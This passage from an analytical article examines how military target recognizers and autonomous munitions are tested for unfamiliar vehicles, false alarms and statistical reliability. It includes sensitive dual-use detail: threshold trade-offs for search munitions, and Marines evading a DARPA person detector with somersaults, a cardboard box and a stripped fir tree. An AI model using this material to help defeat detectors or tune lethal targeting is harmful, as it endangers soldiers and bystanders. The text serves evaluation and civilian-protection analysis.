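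An analyst who knew the ratio could make this correction in seconds. But the ratio varies by road and between day and night, and it changes when civilians flee or an army reroutes its supplies. The correction also assumes that the other vehicles resemble the non-targets used to measure the false-alarm rate.

Test ranges rarely reproduce a realistic ratio of targets to other vehicles because testers most need to observe targets. To record 100 passes by targets on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a target, they would also have to record 9,900 passes by other vehicles. A test with mostly targets needs far fewer passes, but it makes the declarations look more reliable. In Richards's experiment, 83.7% of the identifier's declarations were correct. The four rates imply that there were nearly three target images for every image of the ZSU-23. If only one image in ten had shown a target,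 about 34% of the declarations would have been correct at the same rates.

Reporting the detection rate and false-alarm rate separately avoids this distortion for software, but not for the people who use it. Silk (1995), in *A Model of False Alarms in Target Acquisition by Human Observers*, analysed US Army tests in which observers searched thermal images for vehicles. In one test, about 85% of the images contained exactly one target. For some images, the testers altered the target to look less like a military vehicle and left the background unchanged. Observers missed more of the altered targets, but they also marked more false ones in the identical backgrounds. Silk concludes that they had learned to expect one target per image and kept looking until they found something. Such expectations affected false alarms more than scene clutter did. Soldiers who train on ranges with many targets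 could develop the same habit and later mistake civilian vans for targets.

### After the recognizer answers "unknown"

An autonomous weapon may simply hold its fire. This can even increase the number of targets it destroys because, as Jacques points out in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, a search munition is lost whenever it attacks. Suppose one vehicle in ten is a target and the munition attacks the first vehicle it declares a target. With the threshold from the table, a munition that encounters up to 20 vehicles hits a target in 34% of flights and something else in 65%. With a stricter threshold, it might declare only 60% of targets and 2% of non-targets to be targets. It would then hit a target in 62% of flights and something else in 19%.

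The advantage depends on having enough vehicles to choose from. With only five on the route, flights hit a target about equally often under the two thresholds (28% with the looser, 26% with the stricter), but they hit something else 52% of the time with the looser threshold and 8% with the stricter. A commander who looked only at targets destroyed might choose the looser threshold for a quiet road, even though it would kill many more bystanders and raise the chance of hitting a target by only two percentage points.

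Whether it is worthwhile for a person to check the "unknown" objects depends on the ratio of targets to non-targets. With 10 targets among 100 vehicles and the original threshold, the recognizer labels 72 non-targets and, on average, half a target as "unknown". An operator would therefore check an average of 145 objects for each missed target found, which takes over an hour at 30 seconds per object. With 90 targets among 100 vehicles, more than a third of the "unknown" objects would be targets. Waiting for identification also has military disadvantages. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* warns that unidentified forces can bring an operation to a pause.

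An operator who checks dozens of harmless vehicles in a row may stop checking. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, write that when a system's output repeatedly fails to help, people may ignore the system altogether or accept its output without understanding it. Their example is an invented air traffic control system, so it does not show how often either happens. They suggest warning operators when a system nears the limits of its design, but add that software may have difficulty detecting this.

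A more specific label might make the checks quicker. Bray and Erteza report an experiment in which a network learned to separate nine MSTAR vehicles from natural clutter. When they tested it on a tenth, the D7 bulldozer, it classified all 274 images as vehicles. A recognizer could therefore report "vehicle, type unknown", which would let an operator skip the rocks and trees. However, the network's vehicle class was named "target", so a weapon acting on the same output would have attacked the bulldozer every time.

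### How soldiers use a confidence display

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested confidence displays on 36 US soldiers in virtual reality and analysed data from 29 of them. Participants had to judge from the camouflage pattern whether a simulated soldier walking towards them was a friend or an enemy. In some rounds, a bar or a row of ten dots above the figure showed the software's estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy. Seven filled dots, for example, meant about 70%. Earlier research had found that people understand counts like this better than percentages.

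The researchers expected the displays to reduce errors but found little evidence that they did, although the displays did change which errors the soldiers made. A wrong "enemy" answer meant that the participant would have treated a friendly soldier as a target. Without a display, the soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy". For figures that started far away in an unmixed camouflage pattern, about 18% of "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38% of "friendly" answers. With the ten-dot display, those rates were 33% and 37%.

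Gardony and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the software when the figure was hard to see. The estimates are rough, and the plausible ranges for the two "enemy" percentages (6–34% and 20–47%) overlap. If the effect is real, the soldiers relied more on the software when the figure was far away, which is when its readings were least accurate. For figures that started nearby, the soldiers remained cautious with or without a display.

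The display also could not show "unknown". Five filled dots could mean that the software had found equally strong signs of friend and enemy, or that the uniform was not in its training data. A soldier might resolve the first case by waiting for the figure to come closer, but in the second the software might still be unable to tell friend from enemy at ten metres.

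## How testers build and stage novelty

To test whether a recognizer can flag unfamiliar objects, testers need objects it hasn't seen. They can't obtain an enemy's future vehicles, so they use stand-ins. They leave a known vehicle out of the training data, combine familiar conditions in new ways, ask soldiers to sneak past the sensor, or change a simulation partway through. A recognizer can do well with one kind of stand-in and badly with another.

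### Held-out vehicles and confusers

In a held-out class test, the tester removes some classes from a labelled image collection, trains the recognizer on the rest, and tests it on all of them. This needs no new images, and the tester already knows the right answer for every image. Scherreik and Rigling (2015), in *An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images*, applied the design to infrared images of wheeled vehicles, armoured personnel carriers and tanks, holding out one or more of these groups. They measured performance on known and unknown classes separately, which helps show whether errors come from confusing known vehicles with each other or from a badly set threshold.

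When testers hold out only the T-72 and keep other tanks in the training data, the unknown class is more similar to the known classes than when they hold out all tanks. An army that expects to encounter a new model of tank learns more from the first test.

The Air Force Research Laboratory has extended SAMPLE, its collection of paired real and synthetic radar images, to test recognizers on unknown vehicles and new variants of known ones. In *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (2023), Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio added the rest of the public MSTAR images, which include other vehicles and variants of SAMPLE's original ten vehicles. A recognizer should reject the other vehicles but still name the variants, so it can't pass the test by rejecting everything unusual.

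Flynn and colleagues used an extended version of SAMPLE with *mission targets*, which the network should name, and confusers, which it should reject. The in-library confusers appear in training, where they teach the network to reject some vehicles. The out-of-library confusers are held out to test whether it also rejects vehicles it has not seen. If a network rejected 95% of in-library confuser images but only 50% of out-of-library ones, it would mostly have learned what the three in-library vehicles look like, and a tester who used only in-library confusers would miss this.

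The test is less strict about thresholds. Flynn and colleagues set theirs at the point on the ROC curve where the share of confusers rejected most exceeds the share of targets rejected. Out-of-library confusers appear only in the test data, so they seem to have fitted the threshold to the same images that were supposed to be new. If so, their reported 74% accuracy with confusers included is a best case, because a fielded system's threshold would have to be set without those images. This problem does not affect their AUROC figures.

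### Which vehicles to hold out

Testing with only one set of held-out vehicles can give a misleading result. The results for SAIP and for the Army's thermal images both depended heavily on which vehicles were held out. With ten vehicles there are 120 ways to hold out three, and a computer can test all of them or a large random sample.

The average over those runs estimates performance on a randomly chosen unknown vehicle, but an enemy's new vehicle is not a random choice. Armies reuse chassis, so it will probably resemble the same army's older vehicles. Testers should therefore also report the worst result and hold out some vehicles whose close relatives remain in the training data.

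Changing the held-out class does not show whether a network can detect new classes if something else always changes with the class. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), a medical example, holds out each of four types of epileptic seizure in turn and retrains the network on the other three. Some recordings of the held-out type come from patients the network has never seen, so it might reject them simply because the patient is new. The paper therefore reports separate results for patients whose other seizures were in the training data.

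Radar images can have the same flaw. The MSTAR images come from two collections, one near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and the other at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in November 1996. If a tester trained a network on vehicles from Alabama and held out vehicles from Florida, the network could reject the held-out vehicles because of their surroundings. This is a realistic worry, since Shaya found that most MSTAR vehicles can be identified from the grass alone. Testers can address it by including known vehicles imaged at the new site. If the network rejects those nearly as often as the held-out vehicles, it is mainly detecting the site.

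### Keeping the unknowns secret

Developers who can see a test's unknown vehicles will fit their software to them, even without meaning to. Suppose a team tries 20 methods that all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.84 on average. The team will report that score, but the apparent improvement will disappear on the next set of unknown vehicles.

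*Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026), a paper on identifying cows by the pattern on their noses, reports such mistakes in its own testing. In a first version of the test, some of the "unknown" cows had been in the network's training data, and the researchers had used the final test images to choose which version of the network to keep. With the threshold set to accept one unknown cow in a thousand, the detection rate was 23.8%, give or take 20.9 points, which is too uncertain to be of much use.

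The researchers then divided the animals into 124 known cows, 50 unknown cows for tuning and 75 unknown cows for the final test. They tested each network on the last group only once. They repeated the procedure with five different divisions, training a new network each time. Military testers could do the same with vehicles, although few collections include as many as 249.

Target recognition specialists saw the need for secrecy long ago. In 2000 the Pentagon chartered a working group to write guidelines for test collections. *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments* (Merle, Reynolds and colleagues, 2002) describes collections with openly distributed images for development and self-testing, plus a *sequestered* portion that only the government holds and uses to judge whether a recognizer is ready to move out of research.

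Most published radar research has no sequestered test data. In *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross warned users that the data in their test package were "completely unsequestered". The package used the public MSTAR images, which had already appeared in about 150 papers, so any developer could look at every supposedly unknown vehicle before the test began.

Pretraining has made it harder to keep test objects secret, because nobody may know exactly which objects a network has seen. According to *COSTARR*, a widely used set of "unknown" images for testing ImageNet-trained networks overlaps with ImageNet's classes by more than 40%. A secret test needs pictures that nobody has posted online, preferably of vehicles that few people have photographed.

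Secrecy also keeps developers from learning why their recognizer failed if they get back only a score. A tester can release some of the used images after each round and replace them, but then needs a steady supply of new unknowns.

### Missions with changed conditions

AFRL released AdaptSAPS in August 2003 to test recognizers under changing conditions. The researchers grouped those conditions by target (such as a vehicle's type, equipment and moving parts), sensor (such as the depression angle) and environment (such as the site).

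The recommended training set is deliberately small, with 72 images of a single T-72 at one depression angle and 72 of plain ground such as grass or forest canopy. The recognizer then goes through ten "missions" of 120 images each and must decide whether each image contains a target. In the baseline mission, 40% of the images show T-72s, including variants, 10% show an artificial test object called Slicy, and 50% show background that an earlier detector had mistaken for possible targets. Another mission replaces only the background, using small buildings and civilian vehicles, so that a drop in performance can be traced to that change. Others change the proportion of targets or add a truck and a bulldozer as confusers, and the hardest mission changes several of these at once.

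After each answer, the package gives the recognizer the correct one, as a human analyst might do later in a real operation, so that it can adapt. Wise and colleagues then combine calibration and separation in one score:

score = (*E* + 1 − *D*) ÷ 2

*E* is the typical gap between the stated probability of a target and the actual share of targets, *D* is the AUROC, and lower scores are better. A recognizer with *E* = 0.10 and *D* = 0.80 scores 0.15, and so does one with *E* = 0.20 and *D* = 0.90, although its stated probabilities are typically off by twice as much. An analyst who relies on those probabilities would prefer the first recognizer, but a weapon with a well-chosen threshold might do better with the second, so testers should report both *E* and *D*.

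The test also makes adaptation easier than it would be in war. The analyst's answers are always correct, and a mission number signals to the recognizer when conditions have changed. Wise and colleagues list imperfect feedback as a possible improvement to the test.

### Covering every pair of conditions

Ten missions are few compared with the number of possible conditions. If a tester lists ten factors, such as paint, scenery, weather and viewing angle, and gives each five levels, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations, which is more than any army will stage.

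*Combinatorial testing* instead covers every combination of a few factors at a time. The table does this for pairs, using three factors with two levels each.

| Test | Paint | Ground | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | Grass | From the side |
| 2 | Plain | Snow | From above |
| 3 | Striped | Grass | From above |
| 4 | Striped | Snow | From the side |

These four tests cover only half of the eight possible combinations, but they include every pair of conditions, such as stripes with snow or snow with a view from above. They would catch a failure that needs two conditions together but miss one that needs all three, such as when a recognizer fails only on striped trucks seen from above in snow.

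Ten factors at five levels form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125 combinations. One test covers 45 of them, so the tester needs at least 25 tests. The real minimum is somewhat higher, because 25 tests can cover each combination exactly once only if there are six factors or fewer. Covering every combination of levels for each group of three factors takes at least 125 tests.

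The method comes from software testing. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, note that interactions among a limited number of components cause nearly all software failures. It is much less certain that this holds for learned recognizers. A single passed test is also weaker evidence for a network than for ordinary software, because a network that recognizes one striped truck in snow may miss the next. If the tester wants 100 images for each of 25 tests, the programme needs 2,500 images, which should include different trucks and be taken at different times.

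### Coverage gaps and errors

Testers can also use combinations to compare a recognizer's training data with the conditions of a planned mission. The measure is

coverage gap = combinations in the mission data but not in the training data ÷ combinations in the mission data

Suppose the training images show plain trucks on grass from the side and from above, but show them in snow only from the side. The mission will involve plain trucks in snow, seen from above. Each of these conditions occurs in training, and so do the pairs "plain, snow" and "plain, from above", but the pair "snow, from above" does not. One of the mission's three pairs is missing, so the gap is 0.33.

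Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, trained a network on about 22,000 satellite images from Southern California, some with planes and some without. On about 10,000 images from Northern California it was 93% accurate, below the 98% they wanted. The northern images contained 67 of 72 possible pairs of image properties, such as a colour level together with the label "plane". The southern images contained only 60 and lacked eight of the northern pairs, all involving planes. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, report that a network trained on the northern images and used in the south had no such drop in accuracy. This fits the smaller gap in that direction, since the northern images lacked only one of the southern pairs.

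The researchers then moved 157 northern images with missing combinations into the training set. Accuracy on the remaining northern images rose to 97%, compared with 95% when they moved 157 randomly chosen images. Some of this advantage may arise because moving the most unusual images into training also removes them from the test. If the original network had got all 157 wrong, their removal alone would have raised its accuracy by about 1.5 points. Testing both networks on the same images would have avoided this problem.

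Cody, Lanus and colleagues ran a more detailed experiment on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 images at each of several rotations. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and which of 25 regions it falls into on a map that groups similar images. A separate network produced the map. They then sorted the rotated images by whether every pair of factor values in them had occurred in training.

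| Rotation | Accuracy, all pairs in training | Accuracy, at least one pair missing | Images with a missing pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | 161 |
| 30° | 76% | 51% | 375 |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | 1,683 |
| 60° | 31% | 10% | 2,126 |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | 3,152 |

Images with missing pairs were clearly harder for the network. But at 45 degrees of rotation, it also got about half the other images wrong, and because there were many more of those, they accounted for three quarters of all errors. Rotation was not one of the factors, so an image could have familiar values for every factor and still be rotated.

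The overall gap was a worse guide than the sorting of individual images. Seven per cent of the pairs were missing from the training data both for digits rotated by 15 degrees and for digits rotated by 75 degrees, but the network classified 95% of the first set correctly and 20% of the second. Accuracy did follow the reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated digits. That measure is harder to justify for a military mission, because it would look at what the mission lacks instead of what is new in it. It would also flag any mission that involves only a small part of the training conditions.

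Early trials without the map region showed no link between coverage and errors. The factors people had chosen by thinking about digits barely changed when the digits were rotated. Cody (2023) acknowledges in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* that the usefulness of coverage measures depends heavily on the dataset. On six public datasets, Cody found that the measures distinguished errors from correct answers better when they used features from a network trained to move different classes further apart.

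Testers can check whether a factor belongs in the grid. Lanus and Freeman describe a method that leaves one combination out of the training data while keeping the amount of data the same, trains a new network, and compares its results on images with and without that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, image resolution, landscape type and time of day affected both how many aircraft the network found and how many of its detections were correct. Season affected only how many it found, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither. Testers must train a new network for every combination, and a result for aircraft may not hold for trucks.

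Testing from a list of factors also misses any factor left off the list, however many levels the listed factors have. Before 2026, a tester might have listed paint colours for Russian trucks without including zebra stripes. Lanus and Freeman write that the conditions that affect a learned system may not be known in advance.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

People trying to beat a recognizer can come up with novel inputs without a list of factors. In the best-known example, Marines somersaulted past a person detector during a trial. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, describes the trial in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, based on the recollections of Phil Root of the research agency DARPA. The detector was part of DARPA's Squad X program, which was meant to help infantry squads notice people approaching them in cities.

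According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, Root challenged them to touch it without being detected. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* adds that the system stood in the middle of a roundabout. Eight Marines tried, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and walked behind it. Neither article includes the other three Marines' methods.

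They also leave out the type of sensor, the detector's threshold and the distance at which it normally detected people. They don't mention having a Marine walk up normally on the last day as a control. Without one, we can't be certain how much of the failure was due to the tricks, though the six days of training make it unlikely that the detector also missed ordinary walkers. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it is even less indicative of what current systems can do.

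A test grid for this detector might have included lighting, distance, clothing and walking speed. The Marines tried ways of moving and hiding that probably nobody would have included. Their goal was to touch the machine, so reaching it exposed the failure without anyone having to predict the cause. Testers could then add posture and carried objects to the grid and measure how much each one affects detection.

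Free play is a poor way to measure how often a recognizer fails. The result depends on how inventive and motivated the participants are, and another squad might have run straight at the sensor. These Marines had also spent six days near it, more time than an enemy meeting it for the first time would have had, but less than one who had captured one. The exercise also tested only whether people could avoid detection, not whether the detector would mistake a moving fir tree for a person when nobody was behind it.

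Root explained the failure partly by contrasting people with vehicles: "A tank looks like a tank, even when it's moving." That has been less true since crews in Ukraine began covering tanks with sheds of scrap metal. Testers could run the same exercise with vehicles by giving soldiers a day to get a truck past a drone using paint, nets and scrap. A second team could try to make a civilian vehicle trigger the recognizer, which would test for the false alarms that harm bystanders.

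### SAIL-ON and novelty partway through a trial

DARPA's SAIL-ON program (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) tested whether software could notice an unannounced change, whereas the Marines and the testers both knew when the game began. Most of the program's published tests cover more than recognition because they involve software agents that play games or plan missions. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the program defined novelty as a situation that violates an agent's assumptions about the world. Some teams built agents, and others designed the novelties.

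*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applies the program's eight levels of novelty to a simulated air strike in which a fighter jet has to destroy an ammunition store near two surface-to-air missile launchers.

| Level | What changes | Example in the air strike |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | A civilian town near the target |
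| Agents | Participants with goals | A launcher's missiles fly further |
| Actions | What a participant can do | A launcher can move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships | A launcher stands closer to a no-fire area |
| Interactions | How participants affect one another | A sensor starts sending false data |
| Rules | Limits on everyone | Every order to fire takes effect late |
| Goals | What others want to achieve | The launchers hunt the jet instead of guarding the store |
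| Events | Something no participant caused | An enemy fighter appears midway |

A higher level of novelty is not necessarily harder. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) explains that the program still uses the word "hierarchy" only for historical reasons. A target recognizer mostly faces the first two levels, because a new vehicle or a new coat of paint changes an object or a participant, but a damaged sensor can also affect the recognizer.

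In the air-strike simulation, conditions stay the same for a set number of battles and then change. Chadwick and colleagues describe an agent that keeps sending aircraft even though the missiles' range has increased, and loses them one after another. They give 1 point for destroying the target, 0.5 for aborting the mission and 0 for failing. The half point rewards caution, much as a recognition test can reward the answer "unknown". They also recognize that some novelties are only a nuisance. If an agent expects a range of 50 km and a missile flies 51 km, the agent has technically met something new but may have no reason to react.

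*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) reports that the software that generated the novelties for the evaluations was not public. After some rounds, the evaluators released a few of the novelties they had already used so that teams could learn from them, and withheld the rest. Agents had to signal when they were confident that something had changed. The evaluators recorded whether and how quickly agents did so, and compared the agents' win rates before and after the change.

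*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives results for one agent that played Monopoly against three standard opponents. In each trial of 100 games, an independent evaluator introduced a novelty during one game and kept it for the rest of the trial. The table shows results for easy, medium and hard versions of each type of novelty.

| Type of novelty | Detection rate (easy, medium, hard) | Games won (easy, medium, hard) |
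|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| New class of object | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Changed attribute | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Changed representation | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

Detecting a change and coping with it were fairly separate abilities. The agent failed to detect two thirds of the harder changes in representation but won slightly more games than before. It detected nearly half of the hard new classes, twice as many as its best competitor, but won only 29% of those games, while the competitor won 43%. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) notes that the labels "easy" and "hard" refer to coping with a novelty, which may be why the hard ones were not always harder to detect. The agent failed to detect new classes, the closest equivalent to an unknown vehicle, in more than half of the trials.

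These conditions made the agent's task easier in some ways. Its developers knew that the program was about novelty, though they did not know what would change or when. The change also stayed in place, so the agent could gather evidence over many games. By contrast, a drone that flies past a milk tanker has only a few seconds of video, and may not encounter another tanker that day.

A recognizer on a reconnaissance aircraft might encounter the same new vehicle repeatedly. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)* describes a test for this case. The software starts with its known classes plus "unknown", groups similar unknown objects during the test, and turns each group into a new class. An analyst could then name 50 sightings of a new launcher at once instead of checking them one by one. DARPA did not use this test in its evaluation.

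### Rendered vehicles and scenery

Simulation lets testers render a vehicle that nobody has photographed and place it in any scene. It is also the only practical way to fill most cells of a large grid. But a simulated image can be unfamiliar merely because it is simulated.

*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains why differences between simulated and real data are hard to avoid with radar. Because the radar's wavelength is about 3 cm, the vehicle models had to match the real vehicles down to parts of that size. The simulated ground was still flat, without the rocks, plants and changes of soil found in a real field, and the simulated vehicles had no dents or dirt.

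Such differences can distort test results in either direction. In Inkawhich's radar experiment, simulated unknown vehicles were harder to flag than real ones after ordinary training, but easier after outlier exposure. The simulated and real sets also contained different vehicles, so simulation may not explain the whole effect. But a tester with only the simulated vehicles would have greatly overestimated how much outlier exposure helps with real ones.

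Testers who simulate an unknown vehicle can simulate known ones too, as a safeguard. If the recognizer rejects a simulated T-72 as often as a simulated milk tanker, its rejection of the tanker is weak evidence that it would reject a real one. Camus and colleagues designed a similar check for their detectors, which they had trained on simulated vehicles inserted into real radar backgrounds. The detectors might have learned to find traces of the insertion instead of vehicles, so the researchers also inserted a simulated tree and a simulated country house, each seen from 21 directions. A detector that reports the house as a vehicle may be responding to those traces.

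Software can make simulated images look more real, but apparently only for vehicles that already have real images. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes earlier research in which a generative network refined synthetic radar images and recognition accuracy reached almost 95%. The same research found that the network could not refine images of classes it had not seen in training, so testers would have only unrefined images of an unknown vehicle.

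The computer model of such a vehicle may also be wrong if it is based on a few intelligence photos. Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues (2025), in *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*, studied such errors by randomly moving the corner points of a computer model before simulating its radar images. They used Slicy, the artificial object from MSTAR, because its simple shapes make it easier to see which part of an image the recognizer responds to. Testers could do the same with a model of a new tank. If small errors in the model change the recognizer's answer, the test result depends more on the quality of the intelligence than on the recognizer.

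### What the Pentagon's JATIC tools measure

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) funds a set of shared test tools called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Kitware, which builds two of the tools, explains in *CDAO JATIC* that military programs had each been developing their own, with no guarantee that these would work together.

Several of the tools examine images before anyone tests a recognizer. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* describes how the DataEval software looks for correlations that a model could learn as a shortcut, such as tanks nearly always appearing on sand. The software also estimates the *irreducible error*, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve with the given data. Two vehicles with the same chassis would raise this rate if many images showed only the chassis. A tester can use the estimate to reject an impossible requirement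 early.

A cleaning tool finds duplicates and statistical outliers. Removing duplicates helps keep the same picture from appearing in both the training and test data. Outliers need more care, because the first three striped trucks in a collection of 10,000 plain ones would also be outliers, and deleting them would remove the images the recognizer most needs.

Unlike combinatorial testing, DataEval's *Coverage* treats an image as uncovered when the dataset has too few similar images. In its example, a collection has plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches. Testers don't have to list "beach" as a factor beforehand, which avoids one weakness of a grid, but they still have to work out what the uncovered images have in common. The tool can flag only images already in the dataset, so it can show that a vehicle is rare but not that it is missing entirely.

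Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) alters test images to imitate a particular sensor and its operating conditions. A tester can increase a disturbance step by step and record when the recognizer starts to fail. This suits blur or poor light, which alter the whole image fairly predictably. NRTK does not turn one kind of object into another, such as an army truck into a milk tanker. Kitware's Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) maps the image areas that most affected an answer. If the map for a "T-72" answer highlights the grass, the tester has found that the recognizer is relying on the background, which would not be apparent from an accuracy score of 99%.

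After fielding, another part of DataEval compares incoming images statistically with the training data. A move from desert to snow would change nearly every image and should be easy to detect, but one unknown vehicle among a thousand familiar ones would hardly change the statistics. The unit would also have to decide how to respond to an alarm. CDAO's 2022 briefing *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* lists the right response to problems in fielded systems as an open question and warns that adversaries will adapt to the systems' weaknesses.

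## What a finite test can claim, and what official rules require

A test may cover a few hundred vehicles, while a fielded recognizer may process thousands in a week. Testers can use statistics to draw conclusions about the thousands from the hundreds, but only if the test vehicles are a fair sample of those the recognizer will process in the field.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose testers pick 300 vehicles at random from the traffic on a road, and the recognizer never makes a serious mistake, such as declaring a civilian vehicle a target. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials all go well is

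chance of no failures = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Higher rates make that result even less likely, so the testers can rule out rates of 1% or more at the usual 95% confidence level. For *n* trials without a failure, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p* gives an upper bound of about 3 ÷ *n*.

| Claim about the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Independent trials needed, all without failure |
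|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below one in a million | About 3 million |

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. A recognizer whose true failure rate is 1% or higher has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that a recognizer that passed has a failure rate below 1%, because that probability also depends on how many bad recognizers enter such tests.

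Testing alone could hardly have ruled out a rare Patriot error, because the three million trials in the last row of the table are more than 70 times the number of coalition flights in the 2003 campaign.

A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. To claim a failure rate below 1% despite one failure, testers need about 475 trials. If developers fix the fault instead, they need new vehicles for the repeat test.

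The trials also have to be independent. If testers take ten pictures of each of 30 vehicles, they have 300 images but may not have 300 independent trials. If the recognizer always gets all ten pictures of a vehicle right or all ten wrong, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. The effective number of trials is usually somewhere between 30 and 300. A test with no failures can't show where, because testers need to see failures to tell whether they cluster on particular vehicles.

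One advantage of this method is that it doesn't require a list of the unknown classes. If one vehicle in 50 on the road is a milk tanker, a random sample of 300 vehicles will contain about six. But testers on a range usually choose vehicles from a list, so their bound covers only the types on that list. They need a separate estimate of how often other types will appear in the recognizer's input.

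### Estimating how often a new type will appear

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed such an estimate from their codebreaking work in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of types that an observer has seen exactly once:

chance that the next object is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all objects seen

Suppose analysts log 500 vehicles on a road, and 12 of them belong to types that appear only once in the log. The estimate is 12 ÷ 500, or 2.4%. This works because each of those 12 vehicles would have been of a new type to someone who had seen only the other 499, while each of the remaining 488 would have been of a type already seen.

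About 24 of the next 1,000 vehicles should therefore belong to types missing from the log. They could all belong to one new type or to 24 different ones. The estimate is fairly rough because the log contains so few vehicles. If another eight types appear exactly twice in the log, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.3% to 4.5%.

The result depends on what the analysts count as a type. They will find more types that appear only once if they record each truck's model and body than if they write "truck" for every truck. For testing a recognizer, the categories should separate vehicles that require different answers from the recognizer, such as an army truck and a milk tanker on the same chassis.

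A person should also check the log. If a closed-set recognizer with ten labels produced it, probably no type would appear only once among 500 vehicles, so the Good–Turing estimate would be zero even if many milk tankers had passed.

Testers can combine the two methods. Suppose 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1% on the listed types, and about 2.4% of traffic belongs to other types. If the recognizer failed on every vehicle of an unlisted type, its overall failure rate could reach 0.976 × 1% + 0.024 × 100%, or about 3.4%. More trials with the listed types would lower this bound to about 2.4% at best. Testing on held-out vehicles could reduce it further if those vehicles resemble the unlisted ones that will turn up.

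### Opponents and new theatres

Both calculations assume that future vehicles come from the same mix as the earlier ones, but an enemy can deliberately change the mix. Suppose a recognizer fails on one truck in 1,000 because of an unusual paint scheme. A random test of 300 trucks would miss this problem 74% of the time. An enemy who discovers it can paint every truck that way, and the same recognizer would then fail on all of them.

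A log of vehicles contains no information about such a decision. A log of Russian supply trucks from early May 2026 might have given a very low Good–Turing estimate, because most of the trucks would have been familiar models in familiar paint. Photos of trucks with dazzle paint began to appear later that month.

Moving to another theatre also changes the mix of conditions, but testers can sometimes correct for the change. Suppose a recognizer fails on 1% of vehicles on dry ground and 12% in snow. If 10% of the test images show snow, its overall failure rate is 2.1%. For a winter campaign with snow in 80% of images, testers can recalculate the rate as 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 12%, or 9.8%. This works only because the test included snow. When the US military took Project Maven's software from the Middle East to the Philippines, testers could not have predicted how well it would work against green backgrounds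 by reweighting results from desert images.

### Failures foreseeable only in kind

Holland Michel's argument about "known unknowns" starts from an autonomous system's need for data that are complete, relevant and accurate, and that match the data used to develop and test it. War makes each of these requirements harder to meet, because conditions are harsh and changing and an adversary interferes. Testers can therefore predict that some vehicles will look unfamiliar, but not exactly how they will look, such as having zebra stripes.

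In a press release from UNIDIR (2021), the UN disarmament institute that published the work, Holland Michel adds that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous systems are unique in having failure modes that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The Patriot accidents cast some doubt on "unique", because nobody had foreseen the chain of events that led to the F/A-18's loss, even though Patriot's rules were readable. A learned recognizer makes this problem worse, because testers can't work out a failure envelope from its rule.

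One reply is that an army doesn't have to foresee every failure if it limits where and how it uses the weapon. Suppose 2.4% of the vehicles in an area belong to types missing from the tests. A munition that passes ten vehicles while searching a short stretch of road for a few minutes has a 22% chance of meeting at least one such vehicle. One that passes 600 while searching a whole district for hours is almost certain to meet one, and will meet about 14 on average. Analysts can also look at the traffic in a small area shortly before the attack.

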